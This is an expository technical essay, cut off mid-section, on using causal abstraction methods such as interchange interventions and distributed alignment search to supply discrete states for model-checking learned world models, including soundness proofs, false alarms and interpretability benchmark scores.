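# Causal abstractions of neural networks as states for model checking world models

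## What does a model checker need before it can prove a world model safe?

A world model is a learned function that predicts the next state of an environment from the present state and an action. Engineers train world models so that a robot, a driving system or a game-playing agent can try out a plan in simulation before acting on it. Model checking, an older technique developed through work on circuits and communication protocols, automatically and exhaustively searches a system's possible states for a violation of a stated property. If the search finishes without finding a violation, this proves that none exists. Applying model checking to a world model requires a set of states small enough to search, and a neural network has no such set built in. Causal abstraction, a way to test by experiment whether a network computes with a given set of high-level variables, may provide one.

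*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the decades-old idea of a world model to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Many people now use the term loosely, for video generators and general simulators. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the classical form as a single equation that maps the present state and an action to a predicted next state.

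An agent seldom observes the whole state, however. One camera image shows where a car is but not how fast it is going. The usual remedy, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) sets out, is to encode the history of observations and actions as a vector of numbers and to train a network to predict how that vector changes. The vector is the hidden state, h. With a for the action and h′ for the next hidden state, the world model is

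h′ = F(h, a)

DreamerV3 is a well-known reinforcement-learning system that learns its behaviour largely inside its own world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports results on more than 150 tasks with one fixed configuration, and versions with 12 million to 400 million parameters. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes its hidden state as having a deterministic recurrent part and a random part made of discrete variables. Because part of this state is random, F strictly gives a probability distribution over next hidden states. A deterministic F is enough for most of the definitions below, and the probabilistic version comes at the end.

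A hidden state typically holds hundreds or thousands of real numbers. If a computer stores each as 32 bits, a vector of 1,000 numbers has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10⁹⁶³³. Rounding each number to "low" or "high" still leaves 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹, which is too many to check one at a time.

### The proposal to prove safety relative to a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed equipping AI systems with a world model, a mathematical specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability of failure. They want the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to allow too many effects rather than too few. Dalrymple launched a programme based on similar ideas at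 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with £59 million in funding according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had changed course because frontier models were improving faster than expected and many of the capabilities it had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for formal modelling and proof, that international consensus on letting powerful AI act only through a verified "gatekeeper" now looks less likely, and that cybersecurity comes first. ARIA has also dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems. The programme now mainly builds tools and will end in late 2027.

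Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for a world model from level 0, no world model at all, to level 5, a specification that holds in all possible worlds. A trained black-box simulator, such as the one in DreamerV3, is at level 1, and models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law are at level 4. One way they mention to move up the levels is to use interpretability tools to distil what a network has learned into verifiable code. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes deploying only the extracted code, never the most powerful networks themselves.

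A less drastic approach leaves the network in place. Suppose the network's thousands of numbers encode a few coarse quantities, such as the distance to an obstacle. Those quantities could be the states of a small model, which a model checker could search instead of the network. Proving anything about F this way requires soundness, the guarantee that a safety property proved of the small model also holds of the network. Even a sound proof would not establish safety on the real road, because F can mispredict the world. Zidan and colleagues count compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent problems.

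### States, steps and exhaustive search

*Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) defines a transition system as a triple (S, I, R). S is a set of states, I is the subset of states in which the system can start, and R is the set of pairs (x, x′) such that the system can go from x to x′ in one step. A world model fits this definition. S is its set of hidden states, I is the set of hidden states the encoder can produce at the start of an episode, and R contains the pair (h, h′) whenever h′ = F(h, a) for some permitted action a.

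A state is reachable if some sequence of steps leads to it from an initial state. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. The simplest kind, and the only kind needed here, names a set of bad states and requires that no reachable state belong to it. (Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, for whatever requirements matter most.)

For a finite system, a model checker starts with the initial states and repeatedly adds the successors of the states it has found, until a round adds nothing new. If it reaches a bad state, it prints the path that led there, called a counterexample. If it finishes without reaching a bad state, the property holds.

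The running example is a toy vehicle with a distance d to an obstacle, from 0 to 9, and a speed s of at most 2. It starts with d at 4 or more. While d is at least 4, the vehicle coasts, and d falls by s at each step. When d is 3 or less, it brakes, so at each step s falls by 1 and then d falls by the new s. Neither number goes below zero, and d = 0 is a collision.

There are 30 combinations of d and s, few enough to search directly. All 18 states with d of 4 or more are initial states. From these the vehicle can reach only eight others, all with d between 1 and 3. No reachable state has d = 0, so the vehicle is safe. But at a speed of 3 it collides from every starting distance, because braking from 3 uses three units of distance and the vehicle never has more than three left when it begins to brake.

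Suppose the pair (d, s) is a hidden state with far too many values to list. Circuit designers faced the same problem. Clarke, Grumberg and Long recall that an early model checker, described in a 1983 paper, verified a simple communication protocol with 20 states. Special languages for describing systems raised the limit to several thousand states. Binary decision diagrams, which store whole sets of states compactly, raised it to 10²⁰ and later beyond 10¹⁰⁰. Clarke, Grumberg and Long merged states to verify a processor circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

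That last figure makes 10⁹⁶³³ look more manageable than it is. The circuit came as a list of named variables, including 64 registers of 64 bits, with a known operation on each. Its verifiers could go through the list and choose what to keep, such as a single bit or a number's remainder after division. A trained network has no such list. Its numbers are unlabeled, and one meaningful quantity may be spread across many of them.

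### Merging states without losing a collision

We merge states with a function τ, called the state map, that sends each state of the original system to one of a small number of high-level states. The original states that τ sends to the same high-level state form a cell. We must then choose which steps to allow between cells.

Existential abstraction adds an edge from one cell to another whenever any state in the first has a successor in the second. A cell is initial if any state in it is initial, and bad if any state in it is bad. The resulting high-level model is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every behaviour of the original and possibly more.

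The soundness proof is by contraposition. Suppose the original system can reach a bad state. Then it has a run x₀, x₁, …, xₙ that begins in an initial state, follows R at every step and ends in a bad state. τ maps each state in the run to a cell that contains it, so τ(x₀) is an initial cell and τ(xₙ) is a bad one. Each τ(xᵢ) has an edge to τ(xᵢ₊₁), because xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁ are the pair of states that the rule requires. (If both lie in one cell, the edge is a loop.) The high-level model therefore has a path from an initial cell to a bad one. It follows that if the high-level model has no such path, the original system can never reach a bad state.

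The argument holds for any number of states, even infinitely many, so it applies to vectors of real numbers as well as to registers. It also holds if the high-level model has unnecessary edges. Clarke, Grumberg and Long rely on this because finding the exact set of edges can take too much computation, so they derive a somewhat larger set directly from the program text. The argument extends to probabilistic systems too. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) again uses a quotient of the original system as the abstract system, and if the quotient satisfies a safety property, so does the original.

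The safety proof is unsound if the model lacks an edge it should have. Omitting the edge from one cell to another asserts that no state in the first has a successor in the second, and a single overlooked state makes that assertion false. Neural networks pose a problem here that circuits mostly do not. One can run a network from a million sampled hidden states and add an edge for every observed transition between cells. This can show that an edge belongs in the model, but no amount of sampling can show that an edge may be omitted, and the safety proof depends entirely on those omissions being correct.

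### False alarms

Give the vehicle three cells: Far for d of 4 or more, Near for d from 1 to 3, and Hit for d = 0. Far has an edge to itself and an edge to Near. For the edges out of Near, here is where each of its nine states goes in one step, written as (d, s):

| | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 3 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (2, 1) |
| d = 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| d = 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1), collision |

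Eight of the nine states stay in Near. The ninth, d = 1 with s = 2, collides. Under the existential rule, one such state is enough to give the high-level model an edge from Near to Hit, so the model checker returns the counterexample Far, Near, Hit.

The alarm is false because the vehicle can never be in that ninth state. Coasting at speed 2 from a distance of 4 or more leaves it at a distance of at least 2, and one braking step reduces its speed to at most 1. According to *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013), over-approximation "introduces new paths, while preserving the original ones", and the path that raised this alarm is one of the new ones.

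The soundness proof used only reachable states, so we could ignore d = 1, s = 2 when drawing edges if we first showed that the vehicle never reaches that state. But the purpose of the check is to find out which states the vehicle can reach. The three cells are also too coarse. Raising the speed limit to 3 makes the vehicle unsafe but doesn't change the diagram of cells and edges, so no checker could distinguish the safe vehicle from the unsafe one using the diagram alone.

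Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, use false alarms to refine the abstraction. When the checker reports a counterexample, their program tries to follow it in the original system. For the vehicle, the states of Near that one step from Far can produce are (3, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 2). The table shows that none of them collides, so the path ends in Near and the alarm is false. The program then splits the offending cell so that the same alarm cannot recur, and runs the checker again. Finding the coarsest split that works is NP-hard, so they use a fast procedure that finds a reasonably good one. On a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches, which their earlier tools could not handle, the program abstracted 144 variables, refined three times and found a subtle error.

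For the vehicle, one more variable would separate the dangerous state from the other eight. The loop is harder to run for a network, because testing the counterexample and choosing a split both require applying F to whole sets of hidden states and accounting for every member, so a good initial choice of variables matters more.

Deleting edges that look implausible can remove false alarms, but it invalidates the safety proof, because the world model might still make the deleted transitions. Adding edges until none can be missing keeps the proof method valid, but every cell then leads to a collision, so the checker can't prove safety. A usable high-level model needs enough edges to be sound and few enough that the checker can prove the world model safe.

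### Simulation, bisimulation and closure

The relation between the vehicle and its three cells is called simulation. A high-level model simulates a low-level one if, whenever a low-level state x corresponds to a high-level state z and x can step to x′, z can step to some z′ that corresponds to x′. Existential abstraction guarantees simulation by construction, and the soundness proof just repeats this matching n times. Dalrymple and colleagues use "sound abstraction" to mean a version of the same relation for probabilistic dynamics.

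A simulation requires steps to match in only one direction, while a bisimulation requires each side to match every step of the other. The three cells don't meet this requirement, because Near can step to Hit but the state (3, 1), which belongs to Near, cannot. A bisimulation that also matches initial states only with initial states and bad states only with bad states eliminates false alarms, because every high-level path then corresponds to a real run.

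Bisimulation is more than a plain safety proof needs, but it is useful for proving that something can be done, not just that something never happens. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2023), in *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories*, study an agent with a coarse and a detailed model of the same task, related by a bisimulation. If the agent has a coarse strategy that reaches the goal whatever the environment does, and can always complete each coarse action, then a detailed strategy for reaching the goal also exists. With simulation alone, the coarse strategy might rely on a step that is possible from only some of the detailed states merged into a coarse state.

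Some questions involve both kinds of claim. In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024) look for the decision that caused a failure, for instance in a neural network that steers a car up a hill in the Mountain Car benchmark. Their definition of a cause requires that certain runs exist and that all runs of another sort end in the failure. They search for the existing runs in an under-approximation, which contains only runs the system can actually produce, and check the "all runs" part in an over-approximation. They rewrite a causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each, as a transition system, and treat an intervention on a variable as a set of transitions into states where it has the imposed value. The same system can therefore be described both as a causal model with interventions and as a transition system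 for model checking.

Closure is the property that the next high-level state depends only on the present high-level state and the action. In symbols, there is a function G such that

τ(F(h, a)) = G(τ(h), a)

for every hidden state h and action a. It is then possible to step the small model forward on its own, without consulting the network again. When F is deterministic, closure and bisimulation nearly coincide. If closure holds, the cell z has one edge for each action, to G(z, a), and every hidden state in z follows it. If closure fails, two hidden states in one cell go to different cells under the same action, and neither can copy the other. One must add that no cell may mix bad states with harmless ones.

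The vehicle's cells are not closed, even where no danger is near. Of two vehicles in Far at speed 1, one at distance 9 stays in Far, while one at distance 4 moves to Near. Existential abstraction includes both edges, so it is sound without closure. However, the lack of closure makes it less precise, because each surplus edge can cause a false alarm.

With probabilities, as in DreamerV3, the right object is a Markov decision process (MDP), a transition system with actions and probabilities. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, give the standard definition of bisimulation for it. A way of sorting states into cells is a bisimulation if any two states x and y in the same cell satisfy, for every action a and every cell G,

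R(x, a) = R(y, a) and P(G | x, a) = P(G | y, a)

Here R is the expected reward, not the step relation from the earlier definition, and P(G | x, a) is the total probability that taking action a in state x leads to a state in G. A safety check can replace the reward condition with the requirement that x and y are both bad or both harmless. The equal-probability condition is again closure, because it means that the current cell and the action determine the probability of each next cell.

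Variables that describe the present may not be enough to predict the future. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with CartPole, a standard exercise in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the immediate reward, but predicting later rewards also requires their velocities. Similarly, for the vehicle, d alone determines whether a collision has happened, but the next d also depends on s.

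## How are high-level variables tied to a network's activations and tested?

A trained network comes without a list of variables, so someone has to propose which coarse quantities it computes with, find the activations that hold them, and test the proposal. The obvious way to find a quantity is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the quantity from the activations. If a probe recovers a vehicle's speed from a world model's hidden states with 99% accuracy, those states contain information about speed, but the world model may not use it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* that what a probe finds is not guaranteed to play any causal part in the network's behaviour.

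Suppose a tiny network has three neurons. Neuron n₁ holds the vehicle's distance, and n₂ and n₃ both hold its speed. While the vehicle coasts, the network predicts the next distance as n₁ − n₂. A probe on n₃ reads the speed perfectly, even though no later computation uses n₃. Distinguishing n₂ from n₃ requires an intervention, which means changing an activation and then running the rest of the network. The prediction changes if we overwrite n₂ with a different speed, but not if we overwrite n₃.

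The difference matters for a state map that reads the speed from n₃. The map sorts hidden states into the right cells as long as the two copies agree. If they disagree on an unusual input that nobody sampled, the network will compute the next distance from a different speed than the one assigned to the cell.

Networks are also unusually easy to intervene on. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers can measure and set every activation exactly, which nobody can do with weather, brains or economies.

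### Two causal models and a translation between them

The theory comes from general research on causality. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) define a causal model with exogenous and endogenous variables. Factors outside the model determine the values of the exogenous variables, and a context, u, assigns a value to each of them. Each endogenous variable has a set of possible values and an equation that computes its value from the other variables. Beckers and Halpern assume that the equations contain no loops, so a context determines the values of all the endogenous variables. An intervention, written X ← x, replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. M(u, X ← x) denotes the resulting values of all the endogenous variables of model M in context u.

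A feed-forward neural network fits this definition. Its input is the context, each neuron is a variable, and each neuron's equation is a weighted sum of earlier neurons followed by an activation function. A short algorithm with named quantities fits it too. Let L be the network (the low-level model) and H the algorithm (the high-level model). To say that H describes L, we need two translations. The state map τ sends each complete assignment of values in L to a complete assignment in H. The intervention map ω sends interventions on L to interventions on H. The condition is that for every context u and every allowed intervention i,

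τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

where τ_U translates contexts. On the left, we intervene in the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate first, then intervene in the algorithm and let it run. Mathematicians say that the two routes commute. Closure has the same form, but with a time step in place of the intervention.

Beckers and Halpern illustrate the maps with an election. The low-level model has 99 voters, two advertisements that may or may not run, and a vote total. The high-level model replaces the individual votes with the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33, and the vote total with the winner. Running an advertisement is an intervention in both models. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes leaves the group's total undetermined, so this intervention has no counterpart in the high-level model and ω is undefined for it.

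An earlier definition, by Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017, let the modeller choose ω freely and compared the models under chosen probabilities for the contexts. Beckers and Halpern show that, under this definition, two unrelated models can each count as a transformation of the other if the only intervention allowed is doing nothing and one context in each model has a probability of 1. They instead require the equation to hold in every context and derive ω from τ. The intervention X ← x then translates to Y ← y exactly when τ maps the set of all low-level states with X = x onto the set of all high-level states with Y = y. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) builds on the same τ-based definition. The counterexample also matters for testing a network on a sample, because a wrong high-level model can pass if the test covers few enough contexts and interventions.

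### Separate neurons for separate variables

A constructive abstraction divides the low-level variables into groups Z₁, …, Zₙ, one for each high-level variable Y₁, …, Yₙ, plus a leftover group that τ does not use. A function τᵢ computes Yᵢ from Zᵢ alone. In the three-neuron network, n₁ corresponds to distance, n₂ corresponds to speed and n₃ is left over. Beckers and Halpern also require that every intervention on the high-level variables be the translation of some low-level intervention. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) restates the definition for neural networks and notes that the functions τᵢ determine τ. Researchers can therefore look for one high-level variable at a time.

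Some sensible high-level descriptions don't divide the low-level variables into separate groups. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its velocity v, height h and mass m, and, more coarsely, by its kinetic energy ½mv² and potential energy 9.81mh. Both energies depend on the mass, so the mass can't belong to just one group. Setting the mass changes both energies, yet ω maps this to no high-level intervention, because suitable values of v and h can still produce every combination of energies. The two energies form an abstraction only if the modeller forbids changing the mass on its own.

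Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice. They conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every abstraction that allows all high-level interventions is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes some that are not constructive.

### Swapping a value between two runs

An interchange intervention replaces some of a network's activations with values from another run of the same network. Arbitrary values, by contrast, may put the network in a state it would never otherwise reach, and we may then learn little from its output. We first run the network on a source input and record the activations assigned to one high-level variable. Then we run it on a base input, overwrite the same activations with the recorded ones, and let the run finish. We do the same with that variable in the high-level model and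 compare the two outputs.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues work through this for a network that computes "p and q". The high-level model copies p into a variable V₁ and q into V₂, and outputs true if both are true. The network receives 1 for true and 0 for false, and has two neurons:

n₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q
n₂ = 0.05p + 0.50q

It outputs true if n₁ + n₂ − 1 is greater than 0. The proposal is that n₁ holds V₁ and n₂ holds V₂.

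| p, q | n₁ | n₂ | n₁ + n₂ − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

All four outputs are correct, but swapping V₁ fails when (false, true) is the base and (true, false) is the source. In the high-level model, V₁ becomes true and V₂ is already true, so the output is true. In the network, n₁ becomes 0.45 and n₂ stays at 0.50, so the sum is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05 and the output is false.

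The 16 ordered pairs of base and source, with two variables to swap, give 32 interchanges. The high-level model outputs true in eight of them, but the network does so only in the two where base and source are both (true, true). In the other six, the network's sum is −0.05 or 0, which counts as false. The two models therefore agree on 26 of the 32 interchanges, or 81.25%.

This percentage is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a variable V and a network with N possible inputs, it is

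IIA(V) = (1/N²) Σ [ H(b, V from s) = κ(L(b, Π(V) from s)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of a base b and a source s, and the bracket is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. Π(V) is the group of neurons assigned to V, and κ turns the network's raw output into an answer such as true or false. If the IIA is 1 over all pairs, the high-level model with V as its only intermediate variable is a constructive abstraction of the network. Large networks have far too many pairs to test, so researchers normally estimate the IIA from a random sample.

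All six failures put the network in a state that no input produces. For instance, no row of the table has both n₁ = 0.45 and n₂ = 0.50. In the four states that do occur, a threshold of 0.25 on each neuron recovers both variables without error, so a safety proof about reachable states could succeed despite an IIA of 81.25%. But for a large network, nobody has a list of the reachable states. The verifier doesn't need that list if a variable works in every combination with the others.

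(Geiger, Wu and colleagues also used the failed swap above as a training example. One update of the weights raised the IIA to 100% without changing any of the four ordinary outputs.)

### Searching for directions instead of neurons

A low score may also mean that the high-level variables were matched to the wrong parts of the network's activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes another network for "p and q". It rotates the input vector by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers and subtracts 1.8. Its output is correct for all four inputs, but each neuron holds a mixture of p and q. On the input (false, true), the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94. On (true, true), the first neuron is 0.60. Replacing −0.34 with 0.60 in the run on (false, true) gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which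 counts as false, while the high-level model gives true. Two of the 32 interchanges fail in this way.

If we rotate the two activations back by 20 degrees before swapping, the first coordinate is exactly p and the second exactly q. We swap one coordinate, rotate forward again and run the rest of the network. All 32 interchanges now agree. The network does encode both variables, but in directions that don't line up with single neurons.

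Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. Let h_b and h_s be the activation vectors at some layer for the base and the source, and let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them. Let Qᵣ be the first r columns of Q. These span the subspace that is supposed to hold the variable. The network continues from the vector

h̃ = h_b + Qᵣ(Qᵣᵀh_s − Qᵣᵀh_b)

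Qᵣᵀh gives the r coordinates of h in the subspace. The formula replaces the base's coordinates with the source's and leaves the base's component orthogonal to the subspace unchanged. Q is an example of an alignment map, an invertible change of coordinates that shows where each variable is stored.

Gradient descent adjusts only Q, to make the network's output after each swap match the high-level model's output. The network's weights and the high-level model's equations stay fixed. The analyst chooses the high-level model, the layer, the size r of the subspace, the pairs of inputs and, in a language model, the text positions to examine.

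Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is computed from outputs alone. The test doesn't need a rule for reading the variable's value from an arbitrary activation vector, because running the high-level model on the source input gives that value. A model checker needs such a rule to sort hidden states into cells, so after a successful search, someone still has to set the boundaries between cells, for example with thresholds along the learned directions.

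Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether (w = x) = (y = z), that is, whether both pairs match or both pairs differ. When the high-level variables were the two equalities, the best rotation reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer. A brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached 60%. A high-level model whose only variable was the identity of the first object stayed near the chance level of 50%. These scores were measured on the same examples used to train the rotation.

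They also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS again found a subspace with an IIA of 100%, this time for the variable "the first word entails the second". But another rotation split that subspace into two parts, one for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 98%. This showed that the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them. A variable can therefore get a perfect score even if the network stores finer variables and computes the proposed one from them later.

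As a check on the method, DAS was run on untrained networks with random weights, which solve the equality task no better than chance. DAS could not raise the IIA with a small hidden layer, but it could with one orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because the larger layer gave it more random structure to search.

### Testing a transformer against a logical specification

The high-level model usually comes from an analyst's guess about how a network might solve a task. *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, 2026) instead takes it from a formal specification, a program that adds 1 to an n-bit binary number. The program is written in B-RASP, a small language in which every value is true or false. B-RASP describes computations that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can perform. The theory behind B-RASP covers transformers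 in which each position copies information from exactly one other position. Trained transformers take weighted averages over many positions, so the theory doesn't guarantee that they will follow the program.

For each output position k, counting from the left, the program computes three things:

- the input bit, bₖ
- the carry, which is 1 if all the bits to the right of position k are 1
- the output bit, which is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two, meaning 1 if exactly one of them is 1

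For example, adding 1 to 1011 gives 1100. The carry into the last bit is always 1, so that bit flips from 1 to 0. The third bit has only a 1 to its right, so it also flips to 0. The second bit has only 1s to its right, so it flips from 0 to 1. The first bit has a 0 among the bits to its right, so its carry is 0 and it stays at 1.

Lu and colleagues compiled the program into a causal model mechanically. Each program variable became a causal variable with the same equation, and each dependence became an arrow. They trained transformers with two layers and about 404,000 parameters on numbers of 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 bits, holding back half of the examples for testing. Every transformer got every test number right. They then ran DAS with r = 1 (one direction per variable) at four places, after the attention block and after the feed-forward block of each layer. Attention moves information between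 positions, and feed-forward blocks compute within one position. For each variable, place and position, they learned a direction from 2,000 pairs and scored it on 1,000 new pairs.

The program suggests where each variable should be. Fetching an input bit is a job for attention, while the carry and the output bit call for feed-forward blocks. The best scores were in just those places, averaged here over five training runs:

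| Variable | Best place | IIA, 8 bits | IIA, 16 bits | IIA, 24 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | Layer 1 attention | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Carry | Layer 1 feed-forward | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Output bit | Layer 2 feed-forward | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The scores for the input bit and the carry are the informative ones, because the output bit scores best just before the final readout, where some direction has to separate an answer of 0 from an answer of 1. Lu and colleagues count a variable as faithfully encoded if its IIA is above 0.95. They report that with a threshold of 0.99, only the input bit in the 8-bit network would pass. In the 16-bit network, the carry still fails in about one swap in 25, even though the network makes no mistakes on its test set.

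Several controls support the result. In an untrained transformer, all three scores were about 0.5. In a transformer with only one layer, which lacks the separate stages the program needs, the lowest score was 0.61. Probes could read every variable with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping along the direction a probe had found gave an IIA of only 0.68 to 0.82. The difference between n₂ and n₃ thus appears in a real network too, with information that is easy to read in places where changing it doesn't have the right effect. Lu and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders, which represent activations using a few features from a large dictionary, without using the program in training. For each variable, one feature pointed in nearly the same direction as the one DAS found.

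Another control is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues replaced the XOR in the output equation with "and" or "or", to see whether DAS would confirm a wrong model. The score for the output bit fell to 0.52 and 0.54, while the input bit and the carry kept their scores of 0.98 and 0.96. They explain that only the output equation had changed. But by their definition, every variable's score depends on the high-level model's final output, which comes from the changed equation. If we swap in an input bit of 1 where the carry is 0, the original model gives 1 and the "and" model gives 0, so the score for the input bit should have fallen too. The "or" model differs from the original only where the input bit and the carry are both 1, which is true of about one position in a random 16-bit number, so it should have scored far above chance on the output bit. Unless there is an explanation for these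 numbers, the wrong-model control deserves less weight than the others.

Lu and colleagues also repeated the search at 500 points during training. In a 16-bit run, the transformer had memorised its training examples by about step 1,800 but didn't solve new ones until about step 18,600. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking. The lowest of the three scores was still 0.56 at step 12,500, and passed 0.95 by step 18,600. The variables appeared in the order in which the program computes them. The rise in score was centred on step 14,500 for the input bit, 16,000 for the carry and 17,200 for the output bit. The overall size of the weights, a common measure of progress, had been shrinking gradually since about step 5,000 and didn't predict when the jump would come. A network can therefore fit its training data perfectly long before it contains the variables that a verifier's proof would rely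 on.

### Why a checker needs variables more than a short list of states

The same task shows why a causal model is worth looking for rather than a finite automaton. A finite automaton reads symbols one at a time, and its only memory is its current state. To add 1 to an n-bit number, it must have stored all n bits by the time it starts on the answer, so the number of states it needs grows as 2ⁿ, or about 16.8 million for 24 bits. The causal model has 72 variables, three at each of 24 positions, and each has a one-line equation.

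The 72 variables give a short description of all 2²⁴ combinations of values that the 24 input bits can take, but they don't reduce the number of combinations. A checker that lists states one by one gains nothing from this description, but one that uses binary decision diagrams can work on the equations directly. The processor circuit that Clarke, Grumberg and Long verified was manageable for the same reason. If DAS can supply a list of variables for a network, the high-level model doesn't have to be small enough to write out state by state.

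Recurrent networks pass a fixed-size state from one symbol to the next, so they have the same problem as the automaton if their numbers have limited precision. Lu and colleagues trained three kinds of network with this limitation, each with about as many parameters as the transformer. The best got 71% of new 8-bit numbers right, 7% of 16-bit numbers and 1% of 24-bit numbers. Many world models, including DreamerV3, have a recurrent part, so a good result on a transformer may not hold for them.

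### Scores on language models

The transformer trained on binary increment learned only that one exact calculation. The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of typical scores for networks trained on broad data. It proposes a high-level model for each of several tasks and compares methods for finding the high-level variables in open language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

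One task is adding two-digit numbers, and the proposed variable is the carry from the ones column to the tens column. With 17 + 25 as the base, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. With 30 + 47 as the source, the carry is 0. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer to 32, since the ones digit stays at 2 and the tens digit loses its extra 1. The interchange succeeds if the language model then outputs 32.

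Another task asks for the continent, country or language of a city, and the high-level model has a variable for each. In the multiple-choice task, the proposed high-level model first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. The table gives the IIA in percent at the best layer. The last column gives the best results from a 2025 competition on the same benchmark, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

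| Variable | Gemma-2 2B, DAS | Llama-3.1 8B, DAS | Llama-3.1 8B, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: letter of the answer | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice: position of the answer | 93 | 91 | 94 |
| City: continent | 85 | 83 | 89 |
| City: language | 70 | 70 | 79 |
| City: country | 67 | 64 | 79 |
| Addition: carry | 35 | 65 | 65 |

These figures are favourable because they come from the best layer for each variable. Averaged over layers, the DAS score for the position of the answer is 77% in both models. The 97% and 100% for the answer's letter are also less impressive than they look. Replacing the entire activation vector, without searching for a subspace, scores 100% at the best layer, since by then the vector contains the source's whole answer. The position of the answer is a better test of whether DAS can isolate a variable, because replacing the whole vector scores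 77% in Gemma-2 and 68% in Llama-3.1, well below DAS.

The carry variable in addition is the most instructive failure. Llama-3.1 answers 96% of the problems correctly, yet even the best method predicts the effect of swapping the carry in only 65% of cases. Mueller and colleagues describe this 65% as a faint sign of success and the Gemma-2 result as no better than chance. They suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a way that no rotation can expose. The competition entries added non-linear functions to DAS but did not improve on 65% for the carry. Arad and colleagues also warn that sufficiently flexible maps can find variables that the network doesn't have.

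Before computing the IIA, Mueller and colleagues also discard every example in which the language model gets the base or the source wrong. This is reasonable for explaining how a model succeeds at a task. But a safety proof also has to cover the network's mistakes, and these scores don't measure whether the variables still work when the network makes one.

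## Does a high score show that the network really has these variables?

DAS searches only for rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible alignment map, including much more flexible ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without further limits on the map, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. We therefore can't learn anything about how a network works from a perfect score if the map was unrestricted.

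### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer, so an activation vector identifies its input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that makes the rest of the network give that answer.
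- The network has a separate neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also find no collisions among 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network. The third assumption can fail for language models with large vocabularies, but this seems to be rare.

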